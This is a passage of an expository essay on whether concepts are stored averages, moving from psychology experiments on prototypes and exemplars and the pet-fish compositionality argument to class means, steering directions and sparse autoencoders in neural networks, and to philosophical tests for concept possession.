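In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia sorted new dot patterns about as well as other people, though they were much worse at recognising patterns they had seen. This suggests that people can keep a summary of a category even when they can't remember the examples. But in 1999 Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery told students they had already seen some patterns too briefly to notice, when they had seen none. The students still sorted the test patterns better than chance, presumably because many of the patterns clustered around a centre and people could pick this up during the test. The patients may also have been learning during the test, which makes their results weaker evidence for a stored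 average.

Current evidence supports neither model for every task, and people may well use both prototypes and exemplars. Exemplar models do better when a category has few members, people see each of them many times, and some members resemble the other category more than their own. Prototype models do at least as well, and often better, early in learning and when a category has many varied members around a clear centre. Caitlin Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Dagmar Zeithamova reported in 2020 that brain activity during learning matched the prototype model in some regions and the exemplar model in others, but during the final test it matched only the prototype model.

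This makes it plausible that the girl in the park relies on exemplars at first, since three leaves are easy to remember. After seeing thousands of leaves, she may rely more on a summary, or on several, such as one for broad leaves and another for needles. But a summary like that contains features, weights and perhaps a record of which features occur together, which makes it very different from a single blurred picture.

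### Odd numbers that are better than others

Even if the girl has a prototype of a leaf, that may not be the same as having the concept. Many psychologists had taken typicality ratings as evidence that concepts have the structure of prototypes. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, collected these ratings for words with definitions that everybody knows. They tested "even number", "odd number", "female" and "plane geometry figure", along with ordinary categories such as fruit and vehicles.

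People did not find it strange to rate 3 a better odd number than 447, or 8 a better even number than 34. They also took less time to confirm that 8 is even than to confirm that 34 is. Yet when the experimenters asked directly, everyone said that a number is either even or not. Armstrong and her colleagues concluded that the ratings reveal little about the structure of concepts, because people gave graded ratings for "odd number" just as they did for "fruit".

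That conclusion goes a little too far, as Laurence and Margolis argue in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (1999). People may have a prototype of an odd number and still know that being odd doesn't come in degrees. On this reading, a prototype contains the usual signs that something belongs to a category, but those signs need not be what makes it belong. Grey hair and a fondness for baking are signs of a grandmother, but Tina Turner was a grandmother without fitting the type, and a kind old woman with no grandchildren isn't one.

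People can be misled by an example's appearance even when they know the rule. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classed 798 as odd, and that people often rejected triangles with three unequal sides. They made these errors even without time pressure and when they could state the definition in full. A sizeable minority thought 400 was more even than 798. A triangle's shape evidently affects whether many people call it a triangle, though Berkeley's geometer knew that the shape didn't matter to his proof.

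These mistakes are good evidence that prototypes affect how people apply words. They are also evidence against the view that a concept is a prototype, because 798 is even no matter how much it looks like an odd number. If fitting the prototype made a number even, these people would not have been mistaken. The same is true outside mathematics, as with the machine that accepted feathers as leaves because of dust on its lens.

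One response treats the prototype as only part of the concept. On *dual theories*, a concept has an identification procedure for quick sorting and a core that settles hard cases. For example, we usually tell a person's sex by hair, clothes and voice, though we know that anatomy takes precedence. This account works well for "odd number", where the core is a definition. But few people could give an adequate definition of "game" or "leaf", and the lack of definitions was one reason psychologists turned to prototypes. People also had the concept of smallpox for centuries while holding badly mistaken views about what the disease was.

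People also have concepts without prototypes, such as Laurence and Margolis's examples "not a wolf" and "frog or lamp". Anyone can tell that a teapot is not a wolf, but nothing is a typical non-wolf, and averaging teapots, planets and other non-wolves wouldn't produce one.

### Pet fish

"Not a wolf" is a phrase that people can build from words they already know. According to Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, prototypes can't explain this ability even in simple cases. The argument runs as follows:

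1. Anyone who can think about pets and about fish can think about pet fish without further lessons. People can have endlessly many thoughts because concepts combine in this way.
2. If concepts were prototypes, the prototype of a pet fish would have to follow from the prototypes of a pet and of a fish.
3. A typical pet is furry and affectionate. A typical fish is grey, medium-sized and wild. A typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl.
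4. Nothing in the first two prototypes tells us to expect the third.
5. So concepts are not prototypes.

Fodor and Lepore regard this as about as certain as anything in cognitive science. They also apply the argument to exemplars, where it works in much the same way. Someone who remembers a hundred pets and a hundred fish, but has never seen a pet fish, still understands the phrase "pet fish" even though she has no memory of anything small and orange that lives in a bowl.

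Dual theorists can accept all of this and reply that only the cores have to combine. A pet fish is a fish that is also a pet, and we learn about bowls and bright colours later by visiting pet shops. This is a good reply, but it implies that a person can understand "pet fish" before she has any prototype of one. *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts* calls living in tanks an "emergent" feature, because it may belong to the prototype of a pet fish but not to that of a pet or of a fish. The paper nevertheless proposes that prototypes are components of concepts and that they do combine.

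The other response is to work out how prototypes combine. An early attempt used fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1, and its degree for a combined category is the smaller of its degrees for the two parts. Laurence and Margolis review counterexamples to this rule. Suppose an apple with bold stripes is an apple to degree 0.3 and striped to degree 0.8. Under the rule, it is a striped apple only to degree 0.3, though it is an excellent striped apple. It is also "not an apple" to degree 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it is an "apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.3, though nothing can be both.

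Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that many of these problems come from fuzzy set theory, not from prototypes. One alternative is to consider every reasonable way of drawing a sharp line between apples and other things. Wherever we draw the line, nothing is both an apple and not an apple. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the idea of a pet fish includes a goldfish bowl.

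In 1988, Edward Smith and colleagues proposed a more detailed model of how an adjective combines with a noun. A prototype has attributes, such as colour and shape, and each attribute has "votes" spread over its possible values. In an invented example, the prototype of a leaf has 24 votes for green, 4 for brown and 2 for yellow. "Yellow" in "yellow leaf" moves all 30 votes to yellow and makes colour count for more when we judge whether something fits, but leaves shape unchanged. The result is a fairly sensible prototype of a yellow leaf, and it follows from the parts by a rule.

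The rule works less well when one attribute affects another. Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people thought small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. Changing the material should therefore change the expected size as well. This requires knowing which sizes go with which materials. Separate averages for material and size don't contain that information, just as the composite of the five-cell bars didn't show which cells go dark together.

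Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, thinks that people combine concepts by letting the concepts' contents interact and by drawing on what they know about the world. In one of his earlier experiments, people were more willing to call chess "a sport which is a game" than to call it a sport. This is a logical error, since every sport that is a game is a sport. The result makes sense if people blend the prototypes of sport and game and find that chess fits the blend fairly well.

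Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, admit that prototypes don't combine in the strict way that Fodor and Lepore demand, but argue that they can still explain what we want concepts to explain. They count it as an advantage that prototypes explain why people's reasoning so often breaks the rules of logic. This is persuasive as an account of how people judge. But someone who denies that chess is a sport, and then calls it a sport which is a game, has contradicted herself, and we can say so only because the meaning of her words doesn't depend on how well chess fits her prototype.

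## Averages inside trained neural networks

Psychologists have to infer from people's mistakes and response times whether they have stored an average. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can read every number inside it. But she can also calculate averages that the network never uses, so she still has to find out whether a given average affects the network's output.

### How a network describes a picture

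A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The layer's outputs form a new list of numbers, called its activation vector for that input. The next layer does the same with this list, and so on. In a network that classifies pictures, the last layer has one output for each class, and the network assigns the picture to the class with the largest output.

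The five-cell pictures that had identical composites are small enough to work through by hand. Class one was the moving bar, three cells wide, and class two was the centred bar that changes width. If *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the cells, a first layer could have these four units:

- *a* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ − 3), which is above zero if the bar is wider than three cells
- *b* = max(0, 3 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ − *x*₅), which is above zero if the bar is narrower than three cells
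- *c* = max(0, (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₄ − *x*₅)/2), which is above zero if the bar is left of centre
- *d* = max(0, (*x*₄ + *x*₅ − *x*₁ − *x*₂)/2), which is above zero if the bar is right of centre

For 11100 the activation vector is (0, 0, 1, 0), and for 11111 it is (2, 0, 0, 0). A second layer with two units can then calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. For these pictures, the first sum is how much the bar's width differs from 3, and the second is how far its centre is from cell 3. So the second layer turns 11100 into (0, 1).

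I picked these weights by hand. A real network usually starts with random weights, and a training program adjusts them. The program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. If width helps to separate the classes, training may produce units that respond to it, even though nobody programmed the network to measure width.

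### Galton's method with different numbers

The class mean is the average of the activation vectors that the examples of one class produce. The second layer gives these:

| Picture | Class | Width's distance from 3 | Centre's distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 01110 | one | 0 | 0 |
| 00111 | one | 0 | 1 |
| **Class mean** | one | 0 | 2/3 |
| 11111 | two | 2 | 0 |
| 01110 | two | 0 | 0 |
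| 00100 | two | 2 | 0 |
| **Class mean** | two | 4/3 | 0 |

The picture 11100, at (0, 1), is 1/3 away from the mean of class one and √(16/9 + 1) = 5/3 away from the mean of class two. It therefore falls to class one, which is correct. The composites of the raw pictures had left it tied. The pictures 00111, 11111 and 00100 also land nearer to the right mean. (01110 belongs to both classes, so no method could settle it.)

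This is still Galton's method, but the numbers now describe width and position instead of the darkness at each point, which accounts for all of the improvement. If the second layer subtracted where it now adds, giving *a* − *b* and *d* − *c*, the numbers would still describe width and position, with a minus sign for narrow bars and for bars on the left. But the moving bars would average to (0, 0) because left cancels right, and the centred bars would too because wide cancels narrow, so the two classes would be tied again.

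With the raw pictures, a person had to decide that position didn't matter before sliding the bars together. A neural network learns which differences to ignore during training, usually with the help of labels people supplied.

### A cat's face that nobody photographed

Labels aren't always necessary. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled stills from ten million YouTube videos. The network had about a billion adjustable connections, and training took three days on a thousand machines. Training adjusted the connections so that the network could reproduce each picture from its own activations while keeping activity low in most groups of units.

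Galton had aligned his portraits, but nobody aligned these stills, so faces and cats appeared in different places, at different sizes and angles. The researchers point out that an earlier network had learned a face detector from aligned pictures of faces, and they regard that alignment as a degree of supervision.

Afterwards they searched for the unit that best separated cat faces from other images. It was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "not a cat" every time. It became known as the cat neuron, mostly because of a picture of a blurry grey cat's face that looks very much like one of Galton's composites.

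The researchers made this picture by search, not by averaging cat photographs. A program looked for the input of a fixed overall size that would drive the unit's output as high as possible. The same search for unit *c* in the small network gives (½, ½, 0, −½, −½), a picture whose last two cells are lighter than blank. No average of the examples could look like that, since none of them has a negative cell. A picture made this way shows an extreme case for the unit, which may look rather different from the typical case.

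Le and colleagues also tried k-means, a method closer to real composites, which sorts pictures into clusters of similar ones and stores the average of each cluster. With 30,000 such averages, it scored 68.5 per cent on cats. The best of the 100,000 templates they cut from the training pictures scored about 67 or 68 per cent. So averaging the raw pictures was hardly better than using one well-chosen piece of a picture, although the researchers had shrunk the pictures for k-means, which may have lowered its score.

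Researchers have since largely stopped expecting to find one unit for each kind of thing. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that language models represent more features than they have units, so features must share units. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. In the language models it examined, reversing the signs of numbers in an activation vector affected a given concept only when the researchers reversed more than about 200 to 500 of them together.

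### Networks that classify by averages

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built averages into their method, whereas the cat neuron only looks like an average. The method learns a new class from one to five examples, a problem similar to the girl's in the park. The network turns each example into an activation vector, and a program averages the vectors for each class into a prototype. The program then passes a new picture through the same network and calculates its probability of belonging to each class from its distance to each prototype, using the same formula as the psychologists' simple prototype model.

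Training makes these averages useful. In each round, the program picks some classes at random, averages a few examples of each, uses the averages to classify other examples from those classes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes. The final test uses classes that never appeared in training, but by then the network has been trained extensively on other classes, just as the girl had seen many things before her walk in the park.

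Prototypical networks classified small colour photographs from five unfamiliar classes with 49.4 per cent accuracy when given one example of each class, and 68.2 per cent when given five. Guessing would score 20 per cent. The best version of matching networks, an earlier method, scored 43.6 and 55.3 per cent. Matching networks weigh the examples separately, much as an exemplar model does, so these results appear to favour prototypes.

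The advantage of averaging is smaller than it looks. With one example per class, the average is the example, so the two methods are equivalent, as Snell and colleagues say. The lead of about six points in that test must therefore come from something other than averaging, such as how the program measures distance or how many classes it uses in each round of training. Snell and colleagues found that squared distance improved both methods considerably. Some of the larger lead with five examples per class probably comes from the same source.

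A bit of algebra shows how little the comparison with an average does on its own. Write *h* for the new picture's activation vector, *m* for a class mean, and *m* · *h* for their dot product, which you get by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Then

−|*h* − *m*|² = −*h* · *h* + 2*m* · *h* − *m* · *m*.

The term −*h* · *h* is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class scores highest. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which is what an ordinary output layer calculates. For 11100, class one scores 4/3 − 4/9 = 8/9 and class two scores −16/9. Snell and colleagues suspect that this simple rule works because the earlier layers can learn everything complicated.

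A class may need several prototypes. If the activation vectors for broad leaves and pine needles lie far apart, a single average will fall between them, perhaps far from the vector for any real leaf. A program could store two averages, but it would first need a way to divide the class. Training can instead change the vectors until the two groups lie close together, and the single-prototype method relies on this. The basic method is still in use, for example in *Knowledge Abstraction for Knowledge-based Semantic Communication* (2025).

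### When the examples become the average

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that ordinary networks can arrive at much the same rule without anyone building it in. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven standard collections of images, and they kept training after the networks had practically stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. During this last phase, they observed four changes, which they call *neural collapse*:

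1. In the last layer before the output, the activation vectors for all the training pictures in one class draw together until they nearly coincide with the class mean.
2. The class means spread out evenly around the overall mean. They become equally long, and the angle between any two becomes the same, as wide as the number of classes allows. For ten classes it is about 96 degrees.
3. The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
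4. The network's answer comes to be whichever class has the nearest mean.

The fourth change follows from the others by the algebra above. If all the class means have the same length, *m* · *m* is the same for every class, so the mean with the largest dot product is also the nearest.

In Galton's composites, the differences between the sitters left a blur. After neural collapse, a class average has almost no blur because the earlier layers have already removed the differences within each class. A sharp class mean is therefore a sign that the network has already sorted its training pictures. It can't explain how the network learned to sort them, just as Galton's clear composites didn't explain how he had picked out similar faces.

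The sorting also follows the labels, right or wrong. In an ideal collapse, a feather mislabelled "leaf" would end up at the leaf mean with the oak leaves.

Later papers, such as *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026), still define neural collapse by these four properties. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) points out that the class means come from the training data, and that the definition alone does not guarantee that a new picture will land near the right mean. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examines language models and lists conditions that full collapse requires, including that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of entries in the activation vector, and that training continues after the network stops making errors.

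Language models don't fit these conditions well. They choose the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities or more, but their activation vectors typically contain only a few thousand numbers. They also can't get every prediction right, since people continue the same sentence in different ways. So we shouldn't expect to find one tidy average per word in them.

### Directions in language models

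A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation vector for each token. Researchers often look for a direction in these vectors that goes with a topic or a style. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of finding such directions. One of the simplest, the *difference of means*, works like this for the Golden Gate Bridge:

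1. Collect 72 texts that bring in the bridge and 72 that don't.
2. Run them all through the model and record the activation vectors at one layer.
3. Average the vectors from the first set, average those from the second set, and subtract the second average from the first.

The subtraction removes what both sets share, such as fluent English. Galton's composites of criminals lacked this comparison. To detect the bridge in a new text, you take the dot product of its activation vectors with this direction, and a high value suggests the bridge is present. To steer the model towards the bridge, you add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes.

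Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 concepts at each of four places in two of Google's small Gemma models. Methods such as the difference of means detected concepts best, even though the test included texts that used a related word in another sense. For steering, however, asking the model in the prompt worked better than any method that changed its activations. A direction that is good for detecting what a text is about can therefore be less good for controlling what the model writes.

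Some "concept vectors" are computed without averaging over examples of the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts a word into the prompt "Tell me about …", records the activation vector at the last token, and subtracts the mean vector for 100 unrelated words. If the word is "leaf", the only large average in the calculation is over the unrelated words. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a similar method with 99 baseline words.

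Another popular method, the *sparse autoencoder*, starts without any list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large stock of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of them:

*h* ≈ constant + *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the features, and each *z* is how strongly a feature is active. A penalty during training keeps most of the *z*s at zero, so each vector is built from only a few features. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one thing people can recognise. Training picks directions useful for rebuilding the vectors, so a feature isn't an average of examples either.

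In the *AxBench* comparison, sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means at detection and steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply that also uses a Gemma model, claims that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

### Several names for one feature

The features of a sparse autoencoder have no names, so a person or another language model usually names each one by looking at the texts that activate it most and describing what they have in common. They can get this wrong as easily as Galton's engraver could misread a composite photograph.

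Suppose that the three texts that activate a feature most are the first three in this table. The numbers are invented.

| Text | About leaves | About autumn | About gardens | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raked up the fallen leaves | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Red leaves covered the lawn | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| October leaves blocked the garden drain | yes | yes | yes | 8 |
| Put a bay leaf in the stew | yes | no | no | 0 |
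| He mowed the lawn in June | no | no | yes | 0 |
| The harvest supper is in October | no | yes | no | 7 |

"Autumn" is a much better name for this feature than "leaf", though "leaf" would be reasonable if we had only the first three texts. The father's green oval had the same problem. More examples like the first three wouldn't help, because choosing between names requires examples that fit one name but not the other. The six texts still don't rule out "the end of the growing season" or some other name that nobody has thought of.

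The strongest examples can also hide how often a unit is wrong. Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that their best face unit responded to most strongly, but even at its best setting, the unit misclassified more than 18 per cent of the 37,000 test images, or about 6,800 of them.

*AxBench* gives these names a fairer test than just looking at the top examples. Wu and colleagues took existing names of features, had a language model write new texts for each name, and checked whether the feature could distinguish them from other texts. A low score might mean that the feature is useless, or that it detects something else well and has the wrong name. The difference of means has an advantage in this test because the researcher picks the concept before collecting the examples. But if nearly all her texts about the bridge also mention San Francisco, the direction she finds may partly represent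 San Francisco.

Liu and colleagues say it is still unclear what criteria show that a feature captures a concept, and they compare what sparse autoencoders recover to "a blurry sketch". They recommend a rival method, so they have a reason to be critical, but their complaint about criteria seems fair.

### Information that later layers don't use

A direction can be correctly labelled and still have no effect on what the network computes next. In the small network, you can tell perfectly from the first layer's vector whether a bar is on the left or the right, because *c* is above zero for one side and *d* for the other. But the second layer only adds *c* and *d*, so swapping them would not change any later result.

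Researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, just as *c* and *d* contain information about the side of the bar. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the network's output changes.

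*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies the language a model writes in. The researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that separates one language from another, then push the activations along it and, in a separate test, remove it. They also push by the same amount in random directions, because almost any large enough push might disturb the output, and a model that starts writing nonsense hasn't been shown to use the direction.

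*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) treats causing an answer and encoding a concept as different properties of a network component, and scores them separately. To score the first, it starts with prompts such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", where the answer is "Dirty", and scrambles the examples so that "House" goes with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small". It then inserts the component's average activation from the unscrambled prompts into the scrambled run and measures how much more likely "Dirty" becomes. The second score measures whether the component's activations are similar for prompts that share a concept, even when their formats differ.

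The strength of an intervention's effect depends on more than the direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits the effect of moving along a direction into three factors. It measures the effect by the probability of words that express the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

*The Signs Were Always There* reports that reversing the signs of the numbers researchers had linked to a concept lowered a model's scores for that concept's words, by 5 to 22 points on average depending on the model. Reversing the signs of random numbers had no such effect, so the model does use the numbers linked to the concept. But this kind of edit could only weaken a concept, and making the model bring one up required a different set of changes.

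### Turning a red rose blue

One experiment comes especially close to Galton's composites because it averages over pictures and then tests whether the average matters. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Each divides an image into 256 patches, produces a vector for each patch, and passes the vectors to a language model along with the question.

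To get a vector for red, the researchers made artificial pictures containing a single red shape in varying positions. They averaged the vectors of the relevant patches, subtracted the overall average, and scaled the result to length 1. They did the same for green, blue, yellow, orange and purple. For comparison, they also trained probes to get a vector for each colour.

Then they replaced one colour with another inside the model. If *v*(red) and *v*(blue) are the two colour vectors and *h* is the vector of a patch, the new vector is

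*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*(red)) *v*(red) + (*h* · *v*(red)) *v*(blue).

The dot product measures how much red there is in the patch. The formula removes that much red and adds the same amount of blue. In a simplified example, *v*(red) is (1, 0, 0) and *v*(blue) is (0, 1, 0). A patch with the vector (3, 1, 5) has 3 units of red, so it becomes (0, 4, 5). The third number, which might relate to petals, stays the same. Patches with no red don't change.

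When they applied this to a photograph of a red rose, Qwen described the rose as blue in fluent, relevant sentences, although its input was still the original photograph. The researchers also tested 60 real photographs, ten for each colour, and the averages were consistently better than the probes at changing the reported colour. The averages did better again for combinations such as "red square" in artificial scenes with several objects.

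This result favors averages, since the vectors came from plain artificial shapes but worked on photographs of real things, and later layers clearly respond to the vectors. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a probe may rely on any difference that happens to separate its training pictures, while an average reflects more of what the red patches share.

The averages may have done better partly because they came from tidy pictures of one shape, while the colour probes were trained on scenes with several. As with Galton's portraits, much of the sorting came before the averaging. Colour is also about the easiest case, because a person can use a colour sample for "red", as Wittgenstein's shopkeeper did, but nobody has a sample of "game". Success with six colours doesn't show that one average would work for a word whose instances have little in common.

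The study also found that the more two concept vectors pointed in the same direction, the more errors the models made, or the less confident they were, when comparing colours or searching among several objects. Such models sometimes report a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a green circle. The link between overlap and poorer performance is only a correlation, but it is what you would expect if overlapping vectors interfere with one another.

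*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar replacement to text, with more specific predictions. Its sentences come in pairs that involve the same relation but different intermediate concepts. An invented pair would be "The capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower is" and "The capital of the country with the Colosseum is". The researchers replace the direction for France with the one for Italy and check whether the model's answer moves towards Rome. They fix the size of the change in advance from the unedited partner sentence, so they can't keep adjusting it until the right answer appears. If "Rome" then becomes more likely, the increase is hard to attribute to general disturbance.

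### What a vector does without a viewer

Some of the old objections to general images don't apply to these vectors. An activation vector has no shape or colour, so the puzzle about the general triangle doesn't come up. The regress of interpretations doesn't begin either, because nothing inside Qwen has to decide whether the vector for red stands for red, for roses or for warm colours. Like the coin-operated lock, the next layer works mechanically, multiplying the numbers by its weights and adding them up.

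The researcher does have to interpret the vector, so the green oval is a problem for her. She can be wrong about what a feature responds to without changing how the network works.

As with the lock, the effect of a stored item depends on the rest of the machine. In the small network, the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) counts towards class one because the second layer adds *c* and *d*, and class one has the larger average for that sum. With other weights in the second layer, the same vector could count towards class two. Researchers allow for this. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* recalculates its concept vectors for every layer and every stage of training that it tests, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* always adds its vectors to the same version of the model that it took them from.

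So the vector for red does not mean red by itself, as a mental picture would in the image theory. You couldn't even move it between the Qwen and Gemma models that Savietto and colleagues studied, because a vector has 3,584 numbers in Qwen and 3,840 in Gemma.

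## When a learned representation counts as a concept

People with aphantasia understand "horn" and "snout" without picturing either, so understanding a general word doesn't require inner pictures, contrary to the image theory. A network whose representation is a list of 3,584 numbers could therefore have concepts even though the list is not a picture.

Whether a learned representation counts as a concept depends on what the system can do with it, so containing an average isn't enough. A researcher can run ten thousand photographs of leaves through a network with random weights, average the activation vectors and call the result "leaf", but this won't make the network able to tell leaves from shoes. Even when later layers do use an average, as with the vector for red, its effect depends on the weights around it.

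A language model learns a probability for every possible next token, and a set of probabilities can keep separate what an average would blend. After "The leaf turned", a model can give high probabilities to "brown" and "red" and almost none to the shades in between, whereas a composite photograph of a brown leaf and a red leaf would show only reddish brown. Some people still describe a whole language model as "the average of the internet", a slogan that *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes among its misconceptions.

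### Drills, rules and reasons

The *Blue Book* distinguishes states of consciousness from states of a mechanism that a theory posits to explain someone's behavior. Researchers don't have to posit a network's mechanism, because they can inspect it. An activation vector lasts only while the network processes an input, but the weights stay the same when it isn't running. The weights are therefore closer to what the girl in the park keeps while she sleeps.

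Wittgenstein compares asking whether a machine could think with asking whether a machine could have toothache. Most people say that it couldn't have toothache, and he points out that they mean this is logically impossible, not just that no machine has had toothache so far. He leaves the matter there for now. But toothache is a state of consciousness, and the girl's understanding of "leaf", which lasts through her sleep, is not. So we need a further premise to apply the verdict on toothache to concepts, for example that only a creature that is sometimes conscious can understand anything. Someone who holds that premise won't give it up because of anything researchers find in a network's activations.

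He also describes two ways to view teaching someone the word "yellow" by pointing at yellow patches. In the first, the teaching is a drill that builds a connection, as an electrician connects a switch to a bulb, and forgetting the word is like the connection breaking. In the second, the teaching supplies a rule that the learner uses when she acts, as a chess player might consult a table that pairs each piece with a diagram of its moves before moving a knight.

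Behaviour that fits a rule doesn't show that a person is using that rule. Suppose a pupil squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 and writes 1, 4, 9 and 16. Wittgenstein says that this fits the rule of squaring and any number of other rules. One of these is *n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), which gives the same four numbers but gives 49 instead of 25 when *n* is 5. The pupil is using the rule of squaring only if its expression is part of his calculation, for example if he writes *x*² and works from that.

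Training a network is a drill that never states what a leaf is, so the trained network doesn't use a definition when it classifies a ginkgo leaf as a leaf. But the father's lesson in the park was much the same, so the lack of a definition is no reason to rank the network below the girl.

A language model can also work from a rule. If a user supplies a definition of "slant rhyme", and the model copies it out and checks "worm" and "swarm" against it, the expression of the rule is part of the process. Wittgenstein thought it didn't matter whether such a calculation took place on paper or in someone's head. But the model might write out the rule and then ignore it, so a tester should change the definition and see whether the answer changes.

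Wittgenstein also distinguishes reasons from causes. If someone explains why she painted a patch red by pointing to a sample labelled "red", she gives a reason, even if she never looked at the sample while painting. If she says that this colour has come to mind ever since a lesson, she gives a cause, which is a hypothesis about what produced her action. When Savietto and colleagues replaced the vector for red and Qwen called the rose blue, they found a cause of the answer. Measuring vectors could not have shown them whether "blue" was the right word for the rose.

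Wittgenstein thinks that how someone was taught, treated only as history, is irrelevant to whether they understand a language. He finds it conceivable, though he admits it sounds paradoxical, that someone understands a language without having learned it. If he is right, a network's unusual history doesn't count against it either.

### Sorting, inferring and recombining

Anyone who has the concept of a leaf can at least sort new things into leaves and other things. A fair test includes things that have only some of a leaf's usual features, such as a yellow leaf, a green feather and a leaf-shaped brooch. But passing this test isn't enough to show that something has the concept, since a coin-operated lock sorts coins and has no concept of money.

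A concept also supports inferences. The girl can infer from "this is a leaf" that the thing came from a plant and will wither, and she knows not to infer that it is green. A researcher could test for this in a network by changing the representation and checking whether related conclusions change too. If replacing the representation of red with that of blue changes a model's description of a rose from red to blue, its output should also no longer describe the rose as matching a red scarf. If only the colour word changes, the edit has mainly affected a label.

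The British philosopher Gareth Evans (1946–1980) proposed another condition, the *generality constraint*. If the girl can think that this leaf is yellow and that this feather is soft, she must also be able to think that the leaf is soft and that the feather is yellow. With four things and three properties, she can have twelve thoughts, and learning a new property adds four more. If she could have only some of the twelve, we would suspect that she had learned whole thoughts by rote and lacked the concepts that seem to make them up.

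The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds that a thinker must be able to have many of these thoughts when the things they are about are absent. An animal that combined its representations only when it saw food or a rival would, for Camp, fall short of conceptual thought. Language models do well on recombination, since they write intelligible sentences about almost any pairing of subject and predicate. Camp's further condition is harder to apply to them because they write only in response to an input. One test would be to ask a model how to shade a seedling, without mentioning leaves, and see whether it suggests a large leaf.

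In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models already have a kind of conceptual understanding. They start from an idea they find in Wittgenstein and others, that understanding something means seeing connections. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding of a thing when it connects many different descriptions of that thing to one internal feature.

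Beckmann and Queloz's main example comes from 2024 research by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. A feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature activated most strongly only when the bridge was present, so "famous landmark" would be the wrong name for it. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described its physical form as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps cause what the model writes.

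This is good evidence that the model detects the same thing in very different inputs. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the feature's ordinary range, and the model then identified itself as the bridge, which a person with the concept of a bridge wouldn't do. A more informative experiment would make a small change to the feature and check whether the expected inferences follow.

The example is also awkward because "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a proper name with a single bearer, so we can learn little from it about general terms. Beckmann and Queloz have better examples. One feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and another responded to eyes, including the colon in a typed smiling face. Beckmann and Queloz treat knowledge of facts and principles separately, as higher forms of understanding. Someone who agrees with Evans could therefore accept all this evidence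 and say it establishes recognition, which is only part of having a concept.

Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, proposes that we credit a system with each ability separately. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same search procedure, and so give the same answers to every question about routes, including routes nobody has asked about before. If both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections between six places in a new area, one might make a new map while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the old map, however long, could have revealed this difference.

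Wu makes the same argument about categories. In the example, each device may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, so there are sixteen combinations. One of six rules determines which devices belong to the category. The table shows which of six combinations would belong under each rule.

| Rule | Charge only | Gate only | Gate, shield, charge | Trigger only | Trigger, shield, charge | Trigger, gate |
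|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Trigger or gate, with charge | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Trigger without shield | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Trigger or gate, without shield | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Charge without shield | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

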